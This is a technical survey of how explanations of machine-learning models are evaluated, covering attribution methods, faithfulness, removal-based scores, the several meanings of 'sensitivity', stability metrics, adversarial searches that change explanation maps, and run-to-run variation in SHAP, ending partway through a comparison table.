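# Sensitivity and stability metrics for explanations of AI models, and counterfactual tests of whether those metrics are valid

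## What do these metrics measure, and what would make an explanation faithful?

Explainable AI is machine-learning research that tries to show people why a model produced a particular output. Its most common product is an attribution, a set of scores for how much each feature of the input mattered to one prediction. The features may be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a review or the columns of a loan application. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to compute these scores. Nobody knows the correct scores for a large model, so researchers grade the methods indirectly, mostly by changing the input and seeing what happens. Stability metrics measure how much the explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Sensitivity metrics, in one of several senses of the term, measure how small a change to the top-scored features is enough to alter the prediction. An altered input that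 receives a different prediction is called a counterfactual, and many of the tests depend on finding one. It is still unclear whether a method that does well on these tests accurately describes what the target model (the model being explained) computed.

### Attributions and the methods that produce them

Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*, fed the review "A very funny movie." to a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. The classifier was a version of BERT, an early neural language model. They then scored each word by several methods, including these three:

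| Method | A | very | funny | movie | full stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| VaPGD (repeated gradient steps) | 0.072 | 0.124 | 0.399 | 0.199 | 0.079 |
| PGDInp (the same steps, multiplied by the input) | 0.996 | 1.009 | 1.055 | 0.999 | 0.994 |

The scales differ from row to row, so only the order within a row is meaningful. The last row shows exponentials, so 1 stands for no importance. "Funny" scores highest in both lower rows, as a reader would hope. The plain gradient gives the words nearly equal scores. Yin and colleagues suspect this is due to saturation, meaning that the model's output has flattened out at this input, so its slope there is close to zero and carries little information.

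A handful of method families recur throughout this field. Gradient methods take the rate at which the model's output changes when a feature changes by a tiny amount, and some multiply that rate by the feature's value. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, starts from a neutral baseline such as a black image, moves in a straight line to the real input, and averages the gradient along the way:

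$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the model, $x$ the input, $x'$ the baseline and $\alpha$ the position along the line. The scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, the difference in output between input and baseline. Occlusion replaces one feature at a time with a reference value and records the drop in output. LIME runs the model on many altered copies of the input, fits a simple linear model to the outputs, and uses the linear model's weights as scores. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory: it adds features one by one and averages each feature's contribution over every possible order. The number of evaluations needed for an exact result doubles with each extra feature, so in practice SHAP usually relies on sampling or shortcuts.

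These methods often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median Spearman correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Spearman correlation compares only the order of the scores. It is 1 when the orders are the same, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The correlation between the VaPGD and PGDInp rows above is 0.8, because "funny" keeps its rank and each of the other four entries moves by one.

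Two explanations of a model can disagree and both be correct. Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use a toy model of a person's capital in ten years, $C = 1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two investments. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar adds far more to the final capital if it goes into $x_2$. But if the person has put 100,000 dollars into $x_1$ and 1,000 into $x_2$, then $x_1$ contributes 105,000 dollars of the final capital and $x_2$ only 10,000. The gradient ranks $x_2$ first and the contribution ranks $x_1$ first, and both rankings describe the model exactly. There is therefore reason to expect metrics to conflict, since a test that changes features slightly will tend to favour the gradient's ranking, while a test that removes features will favour the ranking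 by contribution.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities that many researchers had conflated. An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. Either can occur without the other. For example, a text generator trained on human-written explanations will produce plausible accounts of another model's decisions, but those accounts may not be faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a model's forecast of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. In that setting, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

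Human approval therefore cannot show whether an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who understood the model well enough to grade an explanation would not need one. Human-marked correct answers do not help either, because a faithful explanation must also account for the model's errors. Improvements in users' decisions are also weak evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and perform better, even though the highlights have nothing to do with what the model computed.

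Ancona and colleagues give a milder case from handwritten digits. For an image of a zero, integrated gradients highlighted the empty space in the middle, which looks like a good reason to call the digit a zero. Occlusion gave a more scattered map. But when the researchers blanked out pixels in the order each map ranked them, occlusion's ranking changed the output faster at first. Integrated gradients' ranking produced the larger change only after about 20 pixels.

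The underlying difficulty is that there is no ground truth, as Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) note in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. If we knew which features mattered to the model, we would not need to estimate their importance. Sundararajan and colleagues add that when a test goes badly, the fault may lie with the attribution method, the model, or the artificial inputs that the test created. They could think of no experiment that would distinguish between these causes.

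What remains is to assume something about faithful explanations and check whether it holds. Jacovi and Goldberg find three assumptions beneath the existing tests:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method that explains two such models differently is then unfaithful.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. An explanation should then change little between such inputs, which is the basis of the stability metrics.
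- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent. Deleting the highest-scored parts should then change the prediction most, which is the basis of the removal tests.

None of these assumptions is secure. Two programs can sort a list into the same order by different procedures, so identical outputs do not establish identical reasoning. Parts of an input often do not contribute independently. In a film review, for example, "very" has little effect without "funny" beside it. The assumption about similar inputs is more useful for identifying bad explanations than for confirming good ones, because one counterexample can disprove an explanation, while proving one would require checking a vast number of inputs.

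Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail such tests on some inputs, because an explanation is an approximation that leaves information out and will sometimes differ from the model. Researchers had come to look for one such input and declare the method unfaithful, which Jacovi and Goldberg consider unproductive. They would rather know how faithful a method is for a given model, task or region of inputs, and whether that is enough to be useful. A method might be faithful enough for classifying the sentiment of film reviews but not for question answering. Their position is sensible, but it requires a way to measure degrees of faithfulness, which they did not provide.

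### Scores from removing features

In language research the usual scale comes from deletion. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, defined two removal-based scores:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

Here $m(x)_j$ is the probability that the model gives to its predicted class $j$ on the full text $x$, $r$ is the set of top-ranked words, and $x \setminus r$ is the text without them. Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 on the full review, 0.40 without "funny", and 0.90 on "funny" alone. Comprehensiveness is then 0.55 and sufficiency 0.05. Higher comprehensiveness is better, but so is lower sufficiency, despite the name. Negative comprehensiveness means that removing the top-ranked words raised the probability of the predicted class. Since any cut-off for "top-ranked"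 is arbitrary, DeYoung and colleagues average the scores over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words.

Yin and colleagues report a comprehensiveness of 0.90 for PGDInp, 0.67 for VaPGD and 0.54 for the plain gradient on the sentence "A very funny movie." The test removes at most half the words, and PGDInp and VaPGD agree on the top word and on the top three as a set. The gap between their scores therefore presumably comes from the second-ranked word, which is "very" for PGDInp and "movie" for VaPGD.

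The ERASER results also show that one method can beat another on removal scores but do worse on plausibility. On film reviews, LIME reached a comprehensiveness of 0.187, compared with 0.129 for attention weights (numbers inside the model that set how much each word contributes to the result) and 0.058 for a random order. But attention weights agreed better with the passages that human annotators had marked, scoring 0.417 compared with 0.280 for LIME on a scale where 1 is perfect.

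Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) proposed another measure of this kind besides removal scores, called infidelity, in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the change in output that an attribution predicts for a perturbation and the actual change. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) treats infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness as competing definitions of faithfulness that conflict.

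A long-standing objection to removal is that it creates inputs unlike anything in the training data. A model's confidence may fall when a sentence has words missing simply because the model wasn't trained on such sentences. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this objection in 2017, and Hooker and colleagues measured the effect. They took an image classifier with 76.68% accuracy and replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with a constant value. Accuracy fell to 0.5%, but new models trained on images with the same damage reached 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore came from unfamiliar inputs rather than lost information.

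Hooker and colleagues also built a dataset with 16 features, only 4 of them informative, and tested the worst possible ranking, which put those 4 last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as features were removed, as if the ranking were good. When they retrained the model, accuracy held until they began removing the informative features. They concluded that a fair test must remove features and retrain, a procedure they named ROAR. However, the retrained model is no longer the model being explained. ROAR can also miss a feature that mattered if another feature carries the same information.

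Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think the complaint needs a better argument. For a single trained model, they write, it is clear why confidence fell, because the features were replaced and this model responds that way. They worry about where the response comes from. Suppose BERT has learned to classify single words, and the test swaps each word for a special mask token. Every explanation then depends on the model's output for that token, which never appeared in the training data. The output will largely reflect the random starting weights and the designer's settings, while people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data. Their remedy is to include partly blanked inputs in training, which lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average across six datasets. That is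 a small loss, but only those who control the training can use this remedy. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes the same condition in its definition of faithfulness, which requires that the attribution predict the effects of a stated family of interventions to within a tolerance and that the training covered those interventions.

The replacement value also biases the test. Painting pixels black to "remove" them changes bright pixels much more than dark ones, so the test undervalues a dark-coloured dog. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues, 2020) gives this example and proposes looking for the smallest harmful change to features instead of removing them. Yin and colleagues applied the idea to text, where deleting words also breaks a sentence's grammar. This reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it,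 because in text the method changes a word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model, and the altered numbers may not correspond to any actual word.

### The meanings of "sensitivity"

Yin and colleagues call their version of this test "sensitivity", a word that already had several other uses. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) describe how different papers use the same term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity. Four uses of "sensitivity" matter most.

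| Use | What it refers to | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues | How much the explanation changes when the input changes slightly | Low |
| Yin and colleagues | The smallest change to the top-ranked features that flips the prediction | Low |
| Sundararajan and colleagues | An axiom: a feature that alone changes the output must get a non-zero score | Satisfied |
| Ancona and colleagues, "Sensitivity-n" | Whether the scores of any *n* features add up to the drop in output when all *n* go | Satisfied |

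The gradient method violates the axiom for the function $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The function rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays flat afterwards. Because $x$ is the only feature, it accounts for the whole change in output between the baseline $x = 0$ and the input $x = 2$. The gradient at 2 is zero, so the gradient method gives $x$ a score of 0, while integrated gradients gives it 1. A companion axiom requires a score of zero for any feature on which the function does not depend.

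Sensitivity-n requires the attributions of any $n$ features to sum to the change in the model's output when those features are removed. Occlusion satisfies it for $n = 1$ by construction, and integrated gradients satisfies it when $n$ is the total number of features. Ancona and colleagues proved that none of the methods they studied can satisfy it for all $n$ unless the model behaves linearly, because one number per feature cannot represent how features interact.

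"Sensitivity" has two other meanings in applied work. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a study of neural networks in geoscience, uses the term for the gradient itself, which is measured in units of output per unit of input, and contrasts it with attribution, which is measured in units of output. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) uses "sensitivity" as another name for comprehensiveness, for which a high value is good.

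From here on, max-sensitivity means the largest change in the explanation over all inputs within a set distance of the original, and minimal-perturbation sensitivity means the smallest change to the top-ranked features that flips the prediction. Low values are good for both, but for unrelated reasons. When max-sensitivity is low, nearby inputs get similar explanations. Low minimal-perturbation sensitivity means that a small change to the top-ranked features is enough to flip the prediction.

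A prediction flips when the input crosses the model's decision boundary, the surface in input space that separates one predicted class from another. Minimal-perturbation sensitivity is the distance from the input to that surface when only the top-ranked features can change. This distance depends on the norm, a rule for expressing the size of a change in many features as a single number. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, as with ordinary distance, and the L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one feature. Changing each of 10,000 pixels by 0.01 and changing a single pixel by 1 both have an L2 size of 1, but their L-infinity sizes are 0.01 and 1.

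## How is the stability of an explanation measured?

A stability test compares two explanations. In most tests, the evaluator alters the input slightly, explains the prediction again, and measures how much the explanation's scores change. The measures differ mainly in what they hold fixed. The simplest only limit the distance between the two inputs. Others also require both inputs to receive the same prediction, or correct for changes inside the model. An evaluator can also run the explanation method twice on the same input and model. Some widely used methods give different explanations each time.

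### Measures that limit the distance between inputs

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, borrowed an idea from calculus. A function is Lipschitz continuous if its output never changes by more than some constant $L$ times the change in its input. They treated the explanation method as the function and estimated $L$ around a single input:

$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{\|x' - x\| \le \epsilon} \frac{\|\Phi(x) - \Phi(x')\|_2}{\|x - x'\|_2}$$

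Here $\Phi(x)$ is the list of scores for input $x$, $x'$ is an altered input and $\epsilon$ is the radius of the neighbourhood. If the input moves by 0.1 and the scores move by 0.5, the ratio is 5. The estimate is local because two very different inputs need not have similar explanations.

Finding the maximum is difficult because many explanation methods are not differentiable, so there is no gradient to follow, and because each explanation takes time to compute. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of where the ratio is likely to be high and uses it to pick the next point. They allowed 200 evaluations per input, but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. A shorter search tends to find a smaller maximum, so this should have made LIME and SHAP look more stable than they were. Methods of their kind were still mostly less stable than the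 gradient methods.

For tables of categorical data, such as criminal records, a change of 0.1 in a feature means little, so the maximum was taken over real records within the radius. This is easy to compute, but the result depends on which records are in the dataset.

One of their examples is a photograph of a bull mastiff. The classifier gave that breed a probability of 0.7308 for the original and 0.7307 for an altered copy that looks the same to a person, yet the two gradient maps were very different. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that no single ratio is ideal, and they use the estimate only to compare methods. Stability also depends on the model being explained. LIME and SHAP gave steady explanations of a linear classifier on a two-dimensional dataset, but their explanations of a small neural network varied considerably between neighbouring points.

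Yeh and colleagues dropped the denominator. Their max-sensitivity, which Sarpong and Commey describe as having become standard, is the largest change in the explanation within radius $r$:

$$\text{SENS}_{\max}(x) = \max_{\|x' - x\| \le r} \|\Phi(x') - \Phi(x)\|$$

This measure can never exceed $r$ times the largest Lipschitz ratio in the same neighbourhood, and it has the advantage of staying finite when the ratio does not. For example, the function $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ from the previous section has a gradient of 1 below $x = 1$ and 0 above. At $x = 0.999$ the explanation changes by 1 over a distance of about 0.001, so the ratio reaches about 1,000. At $x = 0.9999$ it reaches about 10,000, and it grows without limit as $x$ approaches 1, while the change itself is never more than 1. Networks built from ReLU units have many such kinks, so a Lipschitz estimate for a gradient method may mostly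 reflect how close the search came to a kink.

To estimate max-sensitivity, Yeh and colleagues drew 50 random points around each input, changing each pixel by up to 0.1. They first scaled every explanation to length 1, so that a method with large scores would not look unstable because of its units. On this scale, 0 means no change, about 1.41 means the two explanations are at right angles, and 2 means they are exact opposites. The gradient multiplied by the input scored 1.16 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, which is an angle of about 71 degrees. SmoothGrad, which averages an explanation over many noisy copies of the input, reduced this to 0.59, or about 34 degrees. On CIFAR-10, a set of much smaller pictures, smoothing left the score at 1.15.

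There is a reason to expect smoothing to help. Yeh and colleagues proved that the max-sensitivity of a smoothed explanation is at most the average max-sensitivity of the original explanation over the region of smoothing. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) gives a bound on the Lipschitz constant of SmoothGrad and of a continuous version of LIME:

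$$L = \frac{\nabla f_{\max}}{2\sigma}$$

The numerator is the largest gradient of the model, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. Doubling $\sigma$ halves the bound, regardless of the number of features. Comparing SmoothGrad with another method therefore partly tests the choice of $\sigma$. A method that returned the same scores for every input would be perfectly stable.

A maximum depends on a single bad neighbour. If 49 of 50 neighbours have the same explanation as $x$ and one has an explanation at distance 1, the maximum is 1 and the average is 0.02. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, defined both versions. Their average sensitivity is

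$$\mu_A(x) = \int_{z \in \mathcal{N}_r} D\big(\Phi(x), \Phi(z)\big)\, P_x(z)\, dz$$

where $D$ is a distance between explanations and $P_x$ says how much each neighbour counts. The neighbourhood $\mathcal{N}_r$ contains only points from the dataset that lie within $r$ of $x$ and receive the same prediction. Real data points avoid the problem of unnatural inputs, but in a small dataset, or among photographs, a point may have no neighbour that close.

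Bhatt and colleagues also showed how to lower the score. If two explanation methods are blended in fixed proportions, the blend's average sensitivity is no higher than the average of the two methods' sensitivities, weighted in the same proportions. They then built a method that explains a point by combining the Shapley values of its nearest neighbours, which is designed to make the explanations of nearby points more similar.

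### Correcting for changes inside the model

A model can process two inputs differently even when they are close together and receive the same label. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, illustrate this with a small network trained on two-dimensional points arranged in circles. They made copies of a point with slight noise added and kept only those whose label did not change. Some of these copies had internal representations (the values in the network's hidden layer) far from the original's and similar to those of the other class. Agarwal and colleagues argue that the explanation should then change, because a faithful explanation follows the model's behaviour.

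They therefore divide the change in the explanation by a change in the input, the representation or the output:

$$\max_{x'} \frac{\left\| \dfrac{\Phi(x) - \Phi(x')}{\Phi(x)} \right\|_p}{\max\big(\Delta(x, x'),\ \epsilon_{\min}\big)}$$

The maximum runs over nearby inputs with the same predicted label, and $\epsilon_{\min}$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The measures differ only in $\Delta$:

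| Measure | $\Delta(x, x')$ |
|---|---|
| Relative input stability | Percentage change in the input features |
| Relative representation stability | Percentage change in the values of a hidden layer |
| Relative output stability | Change in the logits, the raw outputs before conversion to labels |

Despite the names, a high value means an unstable explanation. Suppose that a 1% change in the input changes the hidden layer by 25% and the explanation by 50%. Relative input stability is then 50, but relative representation stability is only 2, because the hidden layer also changed substantially. Relative representation stability requires access to the model's internals, while relative output stability is meant for cases where that access is unavailable.

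Agarwal and colleagues use percentage changes so that they can compare methods whose scores have different ranges. Because the formula divides each feature's change by that feature's original score, a rise from 0.001 to 0.003 counts as much as a rise from 0.1 to 0.3. Features that the explanation scores as irrelevant can therefore dominate the result. The constant $\epsilon_{\min}$ doesn't prevent this, because it only sets a minimum for the denominator of the full fraction.

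The experiments covered seven explanation methods, including random scores as a control, on three tabular datasets about credit, bail and income. Each of the 100 test points had 50 noisy copies. SmoothGrad was the most stable method on the representation and output versions of the metric, by an average of 12.7%. The input version gave lower medians than the other two for every method because its denominator was larger, so scores from different versions cannot be compared.

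### Choosing the altered input

All of these maxima depend on how the evaluator looks for the altered input. Random noise is the cheapest choice, but it can only underestimate the worst case. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for the worst case directly:

$$\max_{\delta}\ D\big(\Phi(x), \Phi(x + \delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon \ \text{ and an unchanged predicted label}$$

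Ghorbani and colleagues' search takes 300 small steps, each in the direction that most increases the difference $D$ between the explanations of the original and altered images, and keeps the change to every pixel within $\epsilon$. It then returns the image with the largest $D$ that still has the original label. They used three versions of $D$. The first lowers the scores of the pixels that originally ranked highest, the second moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and the third, a targeted version, raises the scores in a region chosen in advance. The search needs the gradient of an explanation that is itself a gradient, and in a ReLU network this second gradient is zero, so they replaced ReLU with a smooth approximation during the search. The resulting images also changed the original network's explanations.

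They used 512 ImageNet photographs that the model had classified correctly, and explained each classification with the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a method that passes contributions backwards through the network relative to a reference input. When they randomly moved every pixel up or down by 8 (presumably on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255), on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 top-ranked pixels stayed in the top 1,000 for each method. Changes of the same size found by the gradient search altered the explanations far more, without significantly altering the model's confidence. In a picture of a trailer truck, the targeted version of the search moved the highlighted area from the truck to a cloud above it. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack.

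The search also worked on influence functions, which explain a prediction by identifying the training images that affected it most. In a test with roses and sunflowers, an average of only two of the five most influential images stayed in the top five after a single step of size 8.

A toy model shows why a directed search beats random noise by so much. Let the output be $S = g(w \cdot x)$, a weighted sum of the pixels passed through a curved function $g$. The gradient score of pixel $i$ is $w_i\, g'(w \cdot x)$. A small change $\delta$ in the input changes every score by the fraction

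$$(w \cdot \delta)\, \frac{g''(w \cdot x)}{g'(w \cdot x)}$$

Suppose that $w$ has length 1 and that its weights are of equal size across $d$ pixels. If each pixel moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction that matches the sign of its weight, $w \cdot \delta$ equals $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel and the typical size is only $\epsilon$. With 10,000 pixels, the directed change is about 100 times as effective. Ghorbani and colleagues found that the smaller CIFAR-10 images were harder to attack, which fits this account. The toy model can't explain how an attack changes the order of the pixels' scores, because its scores all grow or shrink by the same factor. That takes a deeper network.

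Ghorbani and colleagues write that the gradient map correctly shows the gradient at both images, and that the maps differ because the network itself is fragile. They do not conclude that the explanation methods are broken.

A gradient search cannot swap one word for another, and it cannot attack a method that is not differentiable. Yin and colleagues therefore built a search from synonyms:

$$\max_{\tilde{x}}\ \mathcal{D}\big(m(x), m(\tilde{x})\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |s_y(x) - s_y(\tilde{x})| \le \tau \ \text{ and at most } k \text{ words replaced}$$

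Here $m$ is the ranking of the words by importance, $\mathcal{D}$ is the difference between two rankings, and $s_y$ is the model's probability for its original prediction. The search starts with the word that the explanation ranks highest, tries its synonyms, and keeps the one that changes the ranking most. It then moves to the next word, until it reaches a limit. Yin and colleagues allowed four replacements and a change in probability of at most 0.1 for BERT, or 0.2 for an older type of network. The stability score is the Spearman correlation between the rankings before and after the replacements, so a high value here means the explanation is stable.

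Capping the change in probability is stricter than requiring the label to stay the same, since a model's confidence can fall from 0.95 to 0.55 without changing the label. But the procedure stops only after the change exceeds the cap, which may be why two of the published BERT examples show changes of 0.12 and 0.15.

One of the test sentences reads "This is a film well worth seeing, talking and singing heads and all." The search replaced "film" with "films", "seeing" with "staring" and "all" with "entirety". BERT's probability stayed the same to two decimal places, but the correlation between VaPGD's rankings for the two versions was only 0.346. Some of the replacements are not synonyms. In other examples, "billion" became "trillion", a "barrel" of oil became a "canon", and staff who were "always willing to help" became "always loan to help". A model might well process such a sentence differently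 and still give the same probability, and a changed explanation would then not be a fault.

The search also lowers the baseline for unrelated rankings. Their average correlation is normally 0, but random scores received −0.34 for BERT on film reviews because the search looks for the worst case.

### Discarding pairs whose prediction changed

If the model labels the altered image differently, the two explanations are for different predictions and should differ. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, argue that measures such as the local Lipschitz estimate and max-sensitivity mix this effect with real instability. Their benchmark keeps a pair of images only if the top predicted class is the same for both. Bhatt et al., Ghorbani et al. and Agarwal et al. had already required an unchanged prediction, but the benchmark also reports the share of pairs kept,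 which is a useful addition.

The benchmark applies five changes that cameras and software might plausibly cause: a rotation of 15 degrees, a shift of 20 pixels, a 1.5-fold increase in brightness, random noise, and heavy JPEG compression. It then compares the two maps in three ways. Structural similarity (SSIM) checks whether the maps look alike, patch by patch:

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{2\mu_1\mu_2 + c_1}{\mu_1^2 + \mu_2^2 + c_1} \times \frac{2\sigma_{12} + c_2}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + c_2}$$

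For each patch of 11 by 11 pixels, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the mean scores in the two maps, $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ the variances and $\sigma_{12}$ the covariance, while $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants. The second measure is the Spearman correlation over all the scores. The third, the Jaccard overlap, compares the sets of the 100 highest scores, dividing the number of entries in both sets by the number in either:

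$$J = \frac{|\text{top}_{100}(A_1) \cap \text{top}_{100}(A_2)|}{|\text{top}_{100}(A_1) \cup \text{top}_{100}(A_2)|}$$

The overall score is the plain average of the three, after rescaling the Spearman correlation to run from 0 to 1. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar tested integrated gradients, LIME, GradientSHAP (which approximates Shapley values by averaging gradients) and Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from the last layers of an image network. The results for ImageNet, averaged over four networks, were:

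| Method | SSIM | Spearman, rescaled | Jaccard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.966 | 0.314 | 0.722 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.706 | 0.603 | 0.060 | 0.457 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.681 | 0.570 | 0.037 | 0.429 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.582 | 0.072 | 0.332 |

The overall scores match the averages only if the Spearman column is already rescaled. If so, 0.5 means no relation between the rankings, and the 0.603 for integrated gradients is an ordinary correlation of about 0.21. The Jaccard overlap of 0.060 for integrated gradients means that roughly 11 of the top 100 entries were the same, compared with roughly 48 for Grad-CAM. LIME and integrated gradients have almost the same rank correlation, but LIME's SSIM is about half as high, a difference that a single score would hide.

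Grad-CAM came first on all three datasets and with all four networks. Its lead over integrated gradients averaged 0.21, about twice the largest difference between networks for any one method. Part of the lead probably comes from Grad-CAM's low resolution. Its map has 7 by 7 cells, which the benchmark stretches to 224 by 224 pixels. Each cell is then 32 pixels wide, so a shift of 20 pixels is less than one cell. A finer map that followed the object exactly would lose points, because the benchmark compares the maps pixel by pixel without undoing the shift or the rotation.

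The same problem also affects the paper's conclusion that tests with noise alone overestimate stability. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar infer this from the overall scores, which were 0.497 for geometric changes and 0.557 for changes in brightness and noise. But a map should rotate with the object. They also acknowledge that few pairs remained after shifting or brightening, so the comparison is mostly between rotation and noise.

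The survival rates are questionable. On average, 34.5% of pairs kept their prediction under noise and 30.9% under rotation, but only 1.0% did under compression, 0.8% under brightening and 0.1% under shifting. These rates partly reflect the set-up, because the networks used on CIFAR-10 still had output layers for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and those used on the COCO dataset had new output layers that were apparently untrained. The published figures also conflict. The highest rate for any network and dataset was 94.4% under noise, 88.1% under rotation, 11.7% under compression, 9.0% under brightening and 0.6% under shifting. Even a dataset with all of these maximum rates would average about 41%, but the paper reports an average of 63.3% for ImageNet. The ranking of the methods may well be right, but the differences between types of change need checking.

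### Differences between runs on the same input

LIME and SHAP rely on random sampling, so their scores can change between runs on the same model and input. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, give the example of an applicant who is refused a loan. SHAP's top three features for the decision are her savings, employment history and the length of the credit. A second run on the same model and application gives her checking account, existing credit lines and credit history. The two lists share no features, although the model's confidence in its decision was high.

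The Shapley value itself is unique for a given model and reference population. The variation comes from estimating it. SHAP needs the model's output when some features are missing, but the model accepts only complete applications, so SHAP fills the gaps with values from other people's records:

$$\hat{f}(x_S) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D_{bg}}\big[f(x_S, Z)\big]$$

Here $x_S$ stands for the features that are present and $Z$ for the borrowed values. These values come from a background sample $D_{bg}$ of perhaps 100 records, so a different sample gives different scores.

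Retraining the model can also change the explanation. Hwang and colleagues separate this effect from SHAP's own randomness by using two random seeds, the numbers that start a computer's random choices. One seed controls training and the other controls SHAP, so changing only SHAP's seed isolates the variation due to the explanation method. They tested six kinds of model. On two small datasets, with 988 and 392 records, most of the disagreement between explanations came from retraining. On census income data with 45,960 records, the model hardly changed between training runs, and most of the disagreement came from SHAP.

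How much instability an evaluator sees depends heavily on the measure. Suppose that two runs produce these scores:

| Feature | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Employment | 0.052 | 0.049 |
| Credit duration | 0.051 | 0.050 |
| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.051 |
| Existing credit | 0.049 | 0.052 |

The metrics give conflicting results for these two runs. The L2 distance between them is 0.0045, about 3% of the length of the first list of scores, which suggests near-perfect stability. But the Spearman correlation is exactly 0, and the top three features have only savings in common, so their Jaccard distance (1 minus the overlap) is 0.8, where 1 means no overlap. In practice, one explanation could lead an applicant to improve her employment record and the other could lead her to improve her checking account.

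Hwang and colleagues found this pattern in the German credit data, where one feature dominated and the next few were nearly tied. In the income data, the top features themselves had volatile scores and often changed places. Across all their models and datasets, the top-three measure showed much more disagreement than the L2 distance. Rank-biased overlap, which compares the top one, top two, top three and so on, giving less weight to each longer list, fell in between. The L2 distance can also be large when the ranking is unchanged, as happens if every score doubles.

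The scores fluctuated less when the model gave a probability above 0.9 or below 0.1 than when its prediction was uncertain. But the scores for these confident predictions were also smaller, so minor fluctuations could still change their ranking.

A Jaccard distance is also hard to interpret without a reference point. For two unrelated rankings, the average distance between their top three features is 0.74 with 8 features and 0.88 with 16. Hwang and colleagues wanted a less extreme comparison than unrelated rankings, so they generated pairs of rankings by randomly disturbing a shared order. The observed disagreement was often close to this baseline, but they had chosen the amount of disturbance to match the variability they observed, which makes the result weaker evidence.

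LIME varies between runs for a similar reason, since it fits its linear model to randomly altered copies of the input. Hwang and colleagues cite two proposals to reduce this variation, both of which take more computing time. Zhang and colleagues (2019) suggested drawing more copies, and Visani and colleagues (2022) suggested averaging over many runs.

Variation between runs can also distort the measures based on nearby inputs. If two runs on the same input differ by some amount, two runs on neighbouring inputs will usually differ by at least as much, however close the inputs are. Dividing that difference by the tiny distance between the inputs then gives a very large Lipschitz ratio. Some of the instability that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found in LIME and SHAP may come from this variation. Rerunning each method on the unaltered input would show how much.

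### What an evaluator must fix and report

A stability score means little without the settings behind it, and these vary widely:

| Source | Limit on the change | Choice of altered input | Comparison | Condition on the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola | 0.1 per feature | Bayesian search, 40 or 200 evaluations | L2 change divided by distance | None in the formula |
| Yeh and colleagues | 0.1 per pixel | 50 random draws | L2 distance at length 1 | None |
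| Ghorbani and colleagues | Up to 8 per pixel in the main examples | 300 gradient steps | Top-1,000 overlap, Spearman | Same label |
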